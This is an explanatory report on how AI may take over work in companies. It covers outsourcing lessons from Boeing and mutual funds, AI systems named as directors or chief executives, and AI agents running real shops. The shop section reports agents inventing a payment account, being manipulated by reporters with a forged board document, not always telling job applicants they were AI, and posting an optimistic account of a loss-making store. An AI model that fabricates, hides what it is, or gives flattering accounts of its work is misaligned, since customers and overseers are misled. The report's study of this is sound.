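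*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford, used payroll records to study employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in those jobs had fallen relative to employment of older people in the same jobs and young people in less exposed ones. The study controlled for company-wide changes, so a bad year at a few employers can't easily explain the gap.

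Skeptics have other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped recruiting at about the time ChatGPT appeared. These companies employ many young programmers. Exposure also measures what AI could do in a job, not what employers used it for. And a fall in job postings or the number of young employees doesn't establish whether AI did the missing work, older staff did it, or it was left undone.

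The studies fit Drago's first step, in which companies hire fewer juniors, better than they fit wholesale replacement. They provide little evidence about middle managers, who are mostly older. Managers could also be losing tasks to software, but figures that compare 22-year-olds with 45-year-olds wouldn't show it.

### Executives

Executives' tasks divide up differently. Suppose the wholesaler's head of operations is considering a second warehouse. She has to forecast sales, compare rents and estimate delivery times, and AI can already do much of this analysis. She also has to persuade the bank to lend the money, the landlord to lower the rent, and the staff that their jobs won't move across town. She is accountable to the board, which can fire her if the warehouse loses money.

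A bank trusts an executive negotiating a loan partly because she has a career and reputation to lose. An AI system has neither, but the company has a reputation, and a contract binds the company whoever negotiated it. So AI could probably take over routine negotiations, such as those over next month's oil price, well before it handled a bank loan. Drago also expects prestige and soft skills to protect senior people more than junior people in some industries.

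Some chief executives talk as if their own jobs were among the easier ones to automate. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that he should be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Google's Sundar Pichai told the BBC the same year that a chief executive's work might be one of the easier things for AI to do one day. Both men run companies that sell AI, and they risk little by saying so. But they are also well placed to know how much of their week is analysis, so their remarks are some evidence about whether AI could do a chief executive's tasks, though much weaker evidence about when a board would appoint an AI to the job.

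Skyfall AI, an American startup, plans to buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million and make an AI system its chief executive, according to Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget*. The system would gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer service and finance, with the aim of doubling revenue in six months. But Skyfall's technology chief said that people should always keep some of the responsibility.

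Liability does more to keep executives in their jobs than to keep their work from being automated. *The looming AI risk* (2026), published by the Swiss business school IMD, argues that companies shouldn't automate middle management because only people can answer for decisions that affect other people. Its main example is the American health insurer Cigna, where an algorithm picked out claims to deny and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied more than 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about 20 hours at that speed.

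Cigna's doctors kept their jobs while the algorithm did most of the deciding. This can happen when a rule requires a person to be involved and the company wants to save money. An executive who signs an AI system's plans could end up in the same position.

A board has little financial reason to replace executives with AI early. The wholesaler has only eight, and their salaries are small compared with the damage one bad decision could do. A board would replace them to get better decisions, but it is hard to show that an AI's decisions are better. When the company builds a second warehouse, it never finds out how the alternative would have gone. AI will therefore probably take over much of the executives' analysis fairly early, while the executives keep their positions until late.

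### The order in different industries

Frontline workers will probably be automated before their managers in office work whose results are quick to check, such as customer support, bookkeeping and much of programming. Companies will probably start by hiring fewer juniors. Managers may lose their jobs soon afterward, because someone who supervised ten people has little to do when only two are left.

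Warehouses, delivery companies and restaurants are likely to automate managers before frontline workers, at least until robots become cheap and adaptable. Software there can already assign and monitor the work, while people still do the lifting and driving. A few supervisors will probably stay on to deal with injuries, arguments and situations the software lacks information about. Factories that buy robots may lose managers and mid-skilled workers at about the same time, if the Canadian results apply elsewhere.

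In law firms and investment banks, AI will probably take over junior tasks first and replace partners last, since clients pay partly for a partner's name and want someone to blame if the advice is wrong. Where the law requires a licensed person, as in medicine, the job may remain even after AI does most of the work.

The wholesaler contains several of these industries. Its purchasing department would lose the buyers first and keep the two managers for a while, while its warehouse would lose shift managers first and keep the people who unload trucks. For some years the company could have human managers supervising AI agents in purchasing and an AI system supervising human workers in the warehouse, so the two departments would be at different stages of the five.

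## What does outsourcing show about giving up whole functions?

Companies handed the work of whole departments to other companies long before AI agents existed. Their experience shows what can happen when a company stops doing work that it still sells. Some kept control of the work, but others found out years later that they couldn't tell whether the supplier was doing it well.

### The hollow corporation

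The term "hollow corporation" became widely known through a special report in Business Week on March 3, 1986. Members of Congress put the report into the Congressional Record twice that month, according to the index in GovInfo's *Business Week (magazine)*. 藤原 explains in *hollow corporationの多面性* that the magazine meant manufacturers that made little or nothing themselves and earned their profits from design, distribution and other services. General Electric, for instance, imported $1.4 billion worth of consumer electronics from Asia in 1985 to sell in the United States under its own name.

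Some of the report's warnings came from inside such companies. An IBM senior vice president said a company that keeps outsourcing for short-term reasons gets worse at understanding how to use new technology and eventually loses its ability to design. Suppliers could also become rivals. Tektronix used to buy 20-inch color displays from Seiko, which then sold its own model for 20% less than Tektronix charged.

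Management scholars later explained how companies get into this position. In "The Core Competence of the Corporation" (1990), C. K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel argued that a company's main strength is a few skills that its people learn together and use in many products. Buying a finished part from outside does little to build those skills. Bettis, Bradley and Hamel warned in "Outsourcing and Industrial Decline" (1992) that a series of outsourcing decisions, each of which looked sensible, could lead a company into decline. Gary Pisano and Willy Shih extended the argument in "Restoring American Competitiveness" (2009) to whole regions, which can lose the suppliers, engineers and trained workers that local companies share.

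Pisano and Shih's laptop example shows the usual sequence. American brands first contracted out the assembly of circuit boards, then the assembly of whole computers. The contractors learned how the parts fit together and took over much of the design too.

The wholesaler could do the same without any AI. It might hire a purchasing service to buy cooking oil, and then have it buy everything else because it already knows the suppliers. Once the ten buyers have left, the purchasing managers can check that the invoices match the contract, but they will find it hard to judge whether a good buyer would have paid less.

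A company can give up production and still do well. Business Week expected outsourcing to make the American economy of the 1990s miserable, but 藤原 noted in 1999 that fast companies with small staffs and many contractors had overtaken the big Japanese manufacturers that did more of their own work.

### A warning at Boeing

Two years before Boeing began designing the 787 airliner, Hart-Smith (2001), one of its senior engineers, warned the company in *Out-Sourced Profits* against outsourcing too much work. He cited Douglas, an aircraft maker that had contracted out much of its DC-10 and, by his account, left all the profits to its suppliers.

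His most useful point is that accountants record some of the costs of outsourcing as general overhead and spread them over the work that the company still does itself. These costs come from new tasks that outsourcing creates inside the company, such as writing specifications, inspecting parts and helping suppliers in trouble.

Suppose a company has ten tasks that each cost $1 million, plus $2 million of overhead. Each task appears to cost $1.2 million, so a supplier who offers to do one for $1.1 million looks cheap. The company outsources five tasks, and managing the suppliers adds $1 million to its overhead. Its total costs rise from $12 million to $13.5 million. But the five remaining tasks now carry all $3 million of overhead and appear to cost $1.6 million each, so outsourcing them looks even more attractive.

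Hart-Smith also asked where a company would find people to write specifications once nobody there made the product. He predicted that suppliers would face little risk, because Boeing would have to rescue or buy any that failed. He thought outsourcing did make sense for jet engines, where a few specialized makers compete and each has enough work to keep its experts and machines busy.

The paper spread quickly among Boeing's engineers, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). A Deutsche Bank analyst called it "more of a rant than anything". Boeing's head of manufacturing said the company would keep its core intellectual capabilities and its ability to fit large systems together.

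### What Boeing handed over on the 787

Before the 787, outside suppliers did about 64% of the work on Boeing's aircraft by value, and engines made up about half of that. The 787 changed the kind of work Boeing outsourced. *Risk Sharing in Joint Product Development* (Zhao, 2016) puts the outsourced share of the development work at 65%, spread over more than 100 suppliers in 12 countries. Vought designed and built the rear fuselage, Alenia the middle, and Mitsubishi the main part of the wings. Boeing defined the parts and how they should connect, made the tail fin, and assembled the aircraft.

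Boeing used to give its suppliers detailed blueprints. For the 787, it gave them looser specifications and had them draw their own blueprints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. Boeing also left suppliers to choose and supervise their own subcontractors, and some passed the engineering on to them. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, claimed that at least one major supplier had no engineering department when it won its contract.

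The contracts made the suppliers "risk-sharing partners" who paid for their own development work and received a fixed price for each aircraft only after Boeing delivered it. In return, they owned the intellectual property in their designs, which assured them that Boeing wouldn't replace them later. So Boeing gave up much of its ability both to check the work and to switch suppliers.

In May 2007 the parts of the first 787 arrived for final assembly. Vought's rear fuselage was 16% complete, with none of its systems installed. A shortage of fasteners had forced the suppliers to use temporary ones, and missing paperwork made it harder to replace them. Boeing's workers had to finish the suppliers' jobs on the assembly line, and the company admitted, "We underestimated how long it takes to do someone else's work."

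The first delivery came in September 2011, 40 months late. Zhao estimates the cost overrun by then at $11 billion or more, including about $5 billion in penalties to customers. Boeing was also carrying $9.7 billion in deferred costs and expected to need 1,100 aircraft and more than ten years to recover the program's cost, according to The Herald's *Boeing faces decade-long challenge in recouping 787 costs*.

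### Taking the work back

In December 2008 Boeing opened a control center with about 27 workstations above its assembly line to follow its Dreamliner partners' work around the clock. The center's head told Dunlop (2009), in *Boeing's integration center helps keep the Dreamliner on track*, "We want to know at three o'clock when something goes wrong in Italy." He didn't believe that opening it earlier would have prevented the Dreamliner's delay. *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (Kotha and Srikanth, 2013) describes the center as one of several changes that meant Boeing could again see what its partners were doing. Boeing also moved some staff closer together and took back some of the suppliers' work.

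Some of that required buying the suppliers out. In 2008 Boeing bought Vought's half of a joint venture that assembled fuselage sections in South Carolina. The following summer, Boeing (2009) agreed to buy Vought's own plant there for about $580 million in cash and canceled Vought's obligation to repay earlier advances. The Los Angeles Times put the total at about $1 billion. That December, Boeing (2009) bought the other half of the joint venture from Alenia.

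Hart-Smith had predicted this, though he was wrong that suppliers would bear almost no risk. Vought's chief executive said the 787 had become too expensive for a company of Vought's size. Jim Albaugh, Boeing's head of commercial aircraft, later said Boeing had spent far more recovering than it would have spent keeping the key technologies closer to home.

Boeing recovered, and the 787 is now the bestselling passenger widebody in history, according to Boeing's *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead* (2026). Boeing could take work back because it still designed and built other airliners, it could borrow billions, and there was a plant it could buy. The wholesaler would have none of these advantages if it wanted its purchasing back and had no buyers left on staff.

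Zhao blames Boeing's contracts, rather than the popular explanation that Boeing outsourced too much. Suppose a one-month delay saves a supplier $3 million on staff and equipment but costs every supplier $2 million in late payment. A supplier is then $1 million better off delaying than not delaying, whatever the others do. But if two suppliers each delay and the delays add up, each saves $3 million and loses $4 million.

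This explains why even competent suppliers might have been slow. Zhao's evidence that they delayed on purpose is weaker, because much of it is mistakes, such as lost paperwork, that Zhao interprets as signs that they didn't care. Zhao proposes making each company pay for the delays it could have avoided, but concedes that it is hard to judge which delays those were when the technology is new. Boeing would have needed the same expertise to enforce such a contract as to supervise the work.

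### Outsourcing that left the company in charge

Nike was already a successful exception in 1986. It described itself as a research, development and marketing company. It decided what shoes to make and had them made in South Korea. A pair that sold for $45 would have cost more than $65 if Nike had made it in the United States.

Apple did something similar with the processors in its phones. It designed them and paid Samsung, its biggest rival in phones, to make them. In 2014 Apple began moving production to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, used both companies the following year, and then used only TSMC. Apple owned the designs and employed engineers who could tell whether a chip met them, so it could make the two manufacturers compete for its orders. But it couldn't have made the chips itself, and today few other companies could make its most advanced ones, so Apple depends heavily on TSMC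 even though it controls what TSMC makes for it.

Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared outsourcing at the aircraft makers Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, and also found mixed results, ranging from very successful to severely delayed.

### Funds that outsource everything

A typical American mutual fund outsources more than Boeing did. It has a board of directors but no employees. An outside company, the adviser, chooses the investments and usually supplies the office staff, the fund's officers and the brand name. The fund resembles a stage 4 company, with the adviser in place of the AI system.

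Fund boards very rarely replace the adviser, although the law allows them to. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a board must review the adviser's contract every year after the first two years, and it can end the contract without penalty on 60 days' notice. Warren Buffett complained in his 2002 letter to shareholders that directors of thousands of funds rehired the same adviser year after year, however poor its results. He gave no count, but a 1969 Senate report had already concluded that a fund can't, as a practical matter, leave its adviser.

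In 1997 the independent trustees of a small-company fund run by the investor Louis Navellier dropped his firm and hired another. The shareholders voted the new firm down, and Navellier's firm got the job back. The shareholders had bought the fund because he managed it, so they saw the trustees as trying to take away what they had paid for.

A low replacement rate therefore doesn't prove that fund boards are inattentive. Dissatisfied investors can also sell their shares back to the fund, which shrinks the adviser's fee without any action by the board. And some boards do replace their managers. In December 2019, for example, the board of the Edinburgh Investment Trust, a British fund, gave notice to its manager, Invesco, after a long run of poor results, and appointed a rival, Majedie.

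A change like that is fairly easy for an investment fund because a separate custodian, usually a bank, holds its assets. The new manager doesn't have to ask the old one for the shares, and anyone can look up their value. The wholesaler's board could copy part of this arrangement by keeping its order records and supplier contracts outside the AI supplier's systems.

### How an AI supplier compares

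| | Boeing's 787 suppliers | A fund's adviser | AI that does the wholesaler's purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Fixed price per aircraft, due after delivery | Yearly fee; 60 days' notice | Usually a fee for use; the supplier may change or retire the system |
| Rival suppliers | Few, with little prospect of replacing a partner | Many | Several |
| Cost of switching | About $1 billion for one plant | Low, if shareholders agree | Low for the software; higher for everything connected to it |
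| Retained expertise | Engineers on other aircraft | Board members, but no staff | None after stage 3, unless the company pays for it |
| Speed | Problems build up over months | Losses show in daily prices | Thousands of orders between monthly reports |
| Who answers in court | Boeing and its suppliers | The adviser, its staff and sometimes the directors | The wholesaler, and perhaps its AI supplier |

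An AI system could be much easier to replace than a fuselage factory. The wholesaler can give a second system last year's sales figures, ask what it would have ordered, and compare the answers before changing anything. But somebody at the company has to know what a good order looks like. If the AI supplier has also set up the links to the warehouse and written the rules for dealing with each vendor, the company may find, as Boeing did, that it doesn't own something it needs.

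Keeping some expertise costs money every year. Suppose the wholesaler spends $60 million a year on goods, and keeping two of its ten buyers would cost $100,000 a year. If it kept none and the AI system failed badly, it might overpay by 2% for the six months needed to hire and train new buyers, a loss of $600,000. Keeping the two buyers therefore pays only if the chance of such a failure is above one in six each year. A board that thinks the chance is one in twenty would expect to save money by letting them go, and its estimate could be right. A company can thus become dependent on AI through a reasonable calculation, as well as through any loss of skill among the managers who stay. Hart-Smith's bookkeeping problem would make matters worse if the budget recorded the cost of checking the AI agents as a cost of the two remaining buyers.

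Courts have so far been reluctant to treat the software as a contractor. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount, even though the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Boeing could at least argue with Vought about what each owed the other. The wholesaler could sue its AI supplier, but standard software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at roughly what the customer has paid.

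### Where the comparison fails

The people who work for a contractor have legal duties of their own. A fund manager who helps the adviser cheat the fund risks a fine, a ban from the industry or prison, even if the boss ordered it. An aircraft inspector who signs for work that nobody did takes a similar risk. Some will refuse such orders or report them. Developers can train an AI system to refuse too, but a court can't punish the system.

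A company that takes a function back can also hire the contractor's staff. Boeing took over Vought's plant and its workers, who already knew how to make the rear fuselage. If the wholesaler ended its contract with a human purchasing service, it could offer jobs to the people who had been doing its buying, but an AI supplier probably has no employees who have bought cooking oil.

The AI agents would leave better records than most departing buyers, and they could help train new buyers. But the wholesaler would still have to find people to train. It could recruit experienced buyers from its competitors, unless they had replaced theirs in the same few years. In that case, the trade would have lost its buyers altogether, much as the regions Pisano and Shih describe lost their engineers.

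## What did the AI systems appointed as directors and chief executives actually do?

A mutual fund has human directors and outsources the work. Since 2014 several organizations have announced roughly the opposite: people still do most of the work, and an AI system gets a seat on the board or the title of chief executive. These are the six best-known cases:

| System | Organization | Announced role | Vote | Who could overrule it | Latest known status |
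|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL (2014) | Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm | Board member | On investments, but without legal standing | The human directors | Its developer dissolved in 2017 |
| Alicia T (2016) | Tieto, a Nordic IT company | Member of one unit's leadership team | Within that team | The rest of the team and Tieto's executives | Unclear |
| Tang Yu (2022) | NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese game developer | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | None announced | The parent company | Still had the title in April 2024 |
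| Mika (2022) | Dictador, a rum producer | Chief executive and future board member | Unclear | The human executives | Unclear |
| Aiden Insight (2024) | IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate | Board observer | No | The board | Attended several meetings |
| SKAI (2025) | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | Board member | Yes, but the regulator considers the appointment illegal | A majority of directors, or the government | Still on the board in 2026, as a pilot |

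### A vote in Hong Kong and another in Scandinavia

Deep Knowledge Ventures invested in drugs for age-related diseases. In May 2014 it announced that VITAL, a program that searched data on life science companies for promising investments, would be the sixth member of its board. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would vote on each investment like the other five members. The firm's Charles Groome said the goal was "to draw attention" while developing the program into an independent decision maker. Finextra's *VC firm appoints algorithm to the board* reported that the firm had licensed VITAL from a British company that same month and had already used it to inform two investments.

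Hong Kong law did not recognize VITAL as a director, and the human directors treated it as an observer. But they reportedly agreed not to make any investment that VITAL didn't support. If they kept to that, VITAL had a veto, which gave it more power than one vote in six would have. The veto came from a private agreement that the directors could drop at any time, and it would have worked just as well without a board seat.

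The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later said that without VITAL the fund would have invested in "overhyped projects" and failed, according to Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. Outsiders can't check whether he is right, and a simple rule against investing in fashionable companies might also have saved the fund. In the same 2017 article, he expected AI to be running Asian companies within five years.

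Alicia T, an AI system that Tieto appointed to a leadership team in 2016, had a smaller job than its publicity suggested. Tieto announced it as the first AI on a leadership team at a company listed on the Nordic exchanges, according to Electronic Specifier's *AI appointed to the leadership of data-driven businesses unit*. The team ran one new business unit rather than the whole company. Alicia T could attend the team's meetings and vote on the unit's direction, according to Finextra's *Tieto appoints bot to leadership team*. Managers could also ask it questions "about anything", though Tieto described the system as a basic construction, according to FinTech Futures' *Alicia key to Tieto's AI leadership team*. Chatbots of 2016 were poor at open-ended questions, so it is hard to see what it could have based its votes on. It is not publicly known to have changed any decision.

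### Two chief executives

Kaminskiy's five years ended in 2022. That August, NetDragon made Tang Yu, which it called "an AI-powered virtual humanoid robot", the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, according to *NetDragon Appoints Its First Virtual CEO*, the announcement in CIO Influence. People still led the listed parent company. In December, however, Cheng (2022) described Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of the parent in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise*, and reported that it discussed problems with staff in the United States and Russia at the same time.

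Answering many employees at once is useful, but a help desk does that too, so it doesn't show that Tang Yu ran anything. Showing that would require evidence of which budgets Tang Yu could approve and whether anyone had to follow its instructions. In April 2024 NetDragon (2024) announced that Tang Yu, still rotating chief executive, had won an industry forum's award for China's best virtual employee of the year. The award was for digital-human products and services, a category that seems to fit Tang Yu.

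Mika is a physical robot built for Dictador by Hanson Robotics, which also made the robot Sophia. *Dictador Hired the First-Ever AI Robot as a CEO* (McQuarrie, 2022) reported that Mika would be the company's "official face". Fox Business' *'Mika' becomes world's first AI human-like robot CEO* called Mika a research project between the two companies. Its tasks included finding potential clients and choosing artists to design bottles, according to IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company*. Dictador also said Mika would be a board member and speak for the company in an online community connected with its art project.

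According to MaltaCEOs.mt, the president of Dictador Europe, Marek Szoldrowski, insisted that Mika was "definitely, in fact, CEO", but also reassured human executives that they would still make the major decisions. At most companies, a salesperson and a marketing manager would do Mika's work of finding clients and choosing artists. Mika was at stage 1 or 2 of the five stages, although its title belonged to stage 4.

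### An observer in Abu Dhabi

IHC claimed less for Aiden Insight, which it gave a seat as a non-voting observer in February 2024. IHC said the system's duties included analyzing data, assessing risks and monitoring compliance. The AI company G42 had developed it with Microsoft. The appointment also advertised a sister company's product, since G42 and IHC both belonged to a $1.5 trillion business empire controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Fortune (2024).

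Aiden attended its first board meeting on May 6, 2024. In a statement carried by Zawya, the company said Aiden had analyzed decades of business data and enabled the board to make well-informed decisions, but it didn't identify any of those decisions. A later update on Zawya said Aiden was carrying out "strategic tasks" for executives between meetings, and now credited its development entirely to Aleria, another Emirati company. The work described is stage 1 work, done for unusually senior staff. It could still influence the board a great deal, since directors who rely on Aiden's dashboard to understand the company may not notice what the dashboard omits.

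### SKAI's voting record

Samruk-Kazyna, a fund wholly owned by Kazakhstan's government, holds large stakes in the country's railway, oil, mining and power companies. The prime minister chairs its board. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), the fund presented the AI system SKAI to the country's president in October 2025 as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Fergana News asked at the time whether this was simply a publicity stunt.

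SKAI is the best documented of the six. It has access to the board's decisions since 2008. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, records that SKAI was elected on September 26, 2025, and took part in six of the seven meetings after that. The report attributes directors' absences to "objective reasons" and does not explain why SKAI missed a meeting. A fund official said in January 2026 that each meeting had three to seven items, and that SKAI gave an opinion on each item and then voted. It had voted in favor of practically all of them, "like the other members", according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).

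The board decides by simple majority. For most of that autumn it had six human members plus SKAI, so a proposal needed four votes, and SKAI's vote could decide the result only if the people split three to three. If nearly everyone voted for nearly everything, the results would have been the same without SKAI's vote. This doesn't show that its analysis was bad, because most proposals that reach a board have already been through committees and are likely to pass. SKAI's written opinions would be better evidence, especially any that led the directors to change a proposal before the vote.

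SKAI's independence is also doubtful. The official said it runs on the fund's own servers but uses a language model owned by a government ministry. The fund seems to have stopped claiming that SKAI is independent. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report, lists SKAI as a member but counts only the four human outsiders as independent directors.

The financial regulator then objected. An association of minority shareholders had asked it about the appointment and published the reply, which the Russian news agency TASS reported in January 2026. Kazakh law allows only human beings ("natural persons") to be directors of a joint-stock company, regardless of who owns the shares. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgment and bear personal responsibility.

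SKAI nevertheless stayed on the board. In March the state news agency Kazinform counted six people on the board and left SKAI out, but a 2026 draft listing document for the state railway, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes it as "an additional member on a pilot basis". A pilot is easy to end, and the six people can pass any resolution without SKAI.

*Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev ordered a reform of the fund and complained of ineffective boards. Kazpravda.kz reports that he also said AI must not become a toy. He didn't mention SKAI in either report, and his complaints covered years before it was introduced. But after SKAI's first year, he evidently didn't think the fund's governance had been fixed.

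### Did the share price go up?

In early 2023 some news coverage linked Tang Yu to a rise of roughly 10% in NetDragon's share price over about six months. During those months China lifted its pandemic restrictions, and its regulator was approving new games again after a long freeze. Either change could affect a Chinese game developer's share price more than Tang Yu's appointment at a subsidiary.

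Luck could also make a company's shares beat the market after it appoints an AI system. Suppose a share price typically drifts 10% a month above or below the market for unrelated reasons. Over six months the typical drift is about 24% (10% times the square root of six), so the shares will beat the market by 10% or more about a third of the time. Three of the organizations in the table, Tieto, NetDragon and IHC, were listed on a stock exchange. If their prices drifted independently, there was about a 70% chance that at least one would beat the market by that much even if the appointments had no effect, and journalists would then write about that one.

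A jump in the share price on the day of the announcement would be harder to attribute to luck, but it would show only that investors liked the news, because the AI system would not have decided anything yet.

### Who may be a director

Kazakhstan's rule is common. Delaware, the legal home of most large American public companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The United Kingdom requires at least one human director and lets other companies fill the remaining seats. An AI system can't take one of those seats because, unlike a company, it isn't a legal person. An AI-run company perhaps could, but a British one would need a human director of its own.

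Companies can largely define the title of chief executive for themselves, so a rum producer could give it to a robot without changing who signed the contracts.

Other kinds of business have weaker rules, and the ban on AI directors doesn't cover all of them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI system could control an American limited liability company under existing law. The company's founder would write an operating agreement that binds it to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. The argument is untested, and critics reply that many states dissolve a company that has no members and that courts would be unlikely to accept the arrangement.

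### How far a board may rely on AI

Human directors may use AI, but they may not hand over their judgment to it. British directors have duties to exercise independent judgment and to take reasonable care. The bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after one trader in Singapore hid enormous losses. An English court later held that directors may delegate work but must keep supervising it, and must understand the business well enough to do so.

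The best-known American warning about hasty board approval comes from a case that involved no computer. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without having read the contract. Delaware's highest court found them grossly negligent, although the sale price was well above the market price. A board that signed the wholesaler's stage 4 plan that quickly would be taking a similar risk.

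Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, if they chose the expert with care. The statute protects reliance on a "person", so it may not cover a report directly from an AI system. The head of operations can present the AI's analysis as her own report, and the board can rely on her. This satisfies the statute's wording and makes the AI's part in the decision harder to see.

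Florian Möslein, a German law professor, concluded in "Robots in the Boardroom" (2018) that directors may use AI for support and delegate particular tasks to it, but must keep the core decisions about running the company. They must also supervise the system, which requires at least a general understanding of how it works. He suggested that directors might one day have a duty to consult AI if it became clearly better than them at some decisions. A director who overruled it would then have to explain why, so agreeing with it would be safer.

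In "Self-Driving Corporations?" (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller of Oxford looked further ahead, to companies that AI runs without people. They expected these to appear first as subsidiaries with a narrow business. Company law is mostly meant to stop managers from being careless or self-serving, and it relies on the threat of liability, which has no effect on software. Armour and Eidenmüller thought the law would have to focus more on the goals people give the system and on who compensates outsiders it harms.

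The present rules make a person responsible for a company's decisions, but courts rarely check whether that person made them. After the Trans Union case, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did. A court also gets involved only if somebody sues. If the wholesaler's owners sit on its board and the AI's plans make money, nobody has a reason to ask how long the directors spent reading those plans.

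### The agents without titles

In all six announcements, an AI system received a title but people stayed in control, with the possible exception of VITAL's veto. The announcements are very weak evidence of delegation, and a company could give AI real authority without announcing a robot. Skyfall AI's planned chief executive is different because it would operate an actual business.

While SKAI was voting with the rest of the board, Samruk-Kazyna also had more than 35 AI agents working in finance, procurement, hiring, legal support and investment, according to its *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. The fund plans to extend them to the companies it owns and wants up to 70% of decisions to have AI support within two years. That support could range from summaries nobody reads to recommendations nobody questions. None of these agents has a board seat, so none needed to be elected, and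 the regulator's letter doesn't apply to them. If the official in charge stops checking and an agent starts deciding which supplier gets a contract, the fund won't have to tell the stock exchange.

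## How well do AI systems run a business when put in charge of one?

Since 2025, a few companies have given AI agents a business to run, with a budget and real customers. The agents can do most of the individual tasks, such as finding suppliers, setting prices and hiring staff, but they are worse at noticing when the business as a whole is going wrong. No independent auditor is known to have confirmed a profit at any of these businesses.

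### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

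Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

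It also made things up. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, and on April 1 it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic couldn't fully explain that episode. The company still concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could probably fix many of the mistakes. Anthropic sells the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but it also put the conclusion to the test within months.

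### An AI boss for an AI shopkeeper

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), shows that weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still couldn't pay for anything without asking a human. People also delivered the goods and stepped in when the agents got into trouble.

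Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided whether Claudius could offer customers lenient terms. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved roughly 89% of the requests for leniency. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management.

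Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they tended to miss the same things. When an employee offered to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The wholesaler would have the same weakness at stage 3 if its coordinating agent and its ordering agents shared a model. A second new agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, worked out better, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, Anthropic thinks.

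Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the system. They manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Hacker News users quoted a passage from the Journal's story in which Claudius received a forged document stating that the board had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted it.

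### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs then decided that vending machines had become too easy for the best models, according to FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop run by a Claude agent named Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna got $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months.

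Luna chose the products and set the prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) says it "effectively acts as the chief executive officer". A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting adds that Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone and interviewed job applicants, though it didn't always tell them it was an AI. When one applicant mentioned that Luna's camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it had no face. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters, including pay when Luna cancels a shift.

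Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Thirteen days in, it wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it had made deals with local artists and started a book club. The shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, and Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. The post may have been accurate, since revenue can grow while a shop loses money, but an owner who read only the post would have been misled, as the wholesaler's head of operations could be by her monthly summary at stage 3. A local reporter who visited the shop in September found no customers there.

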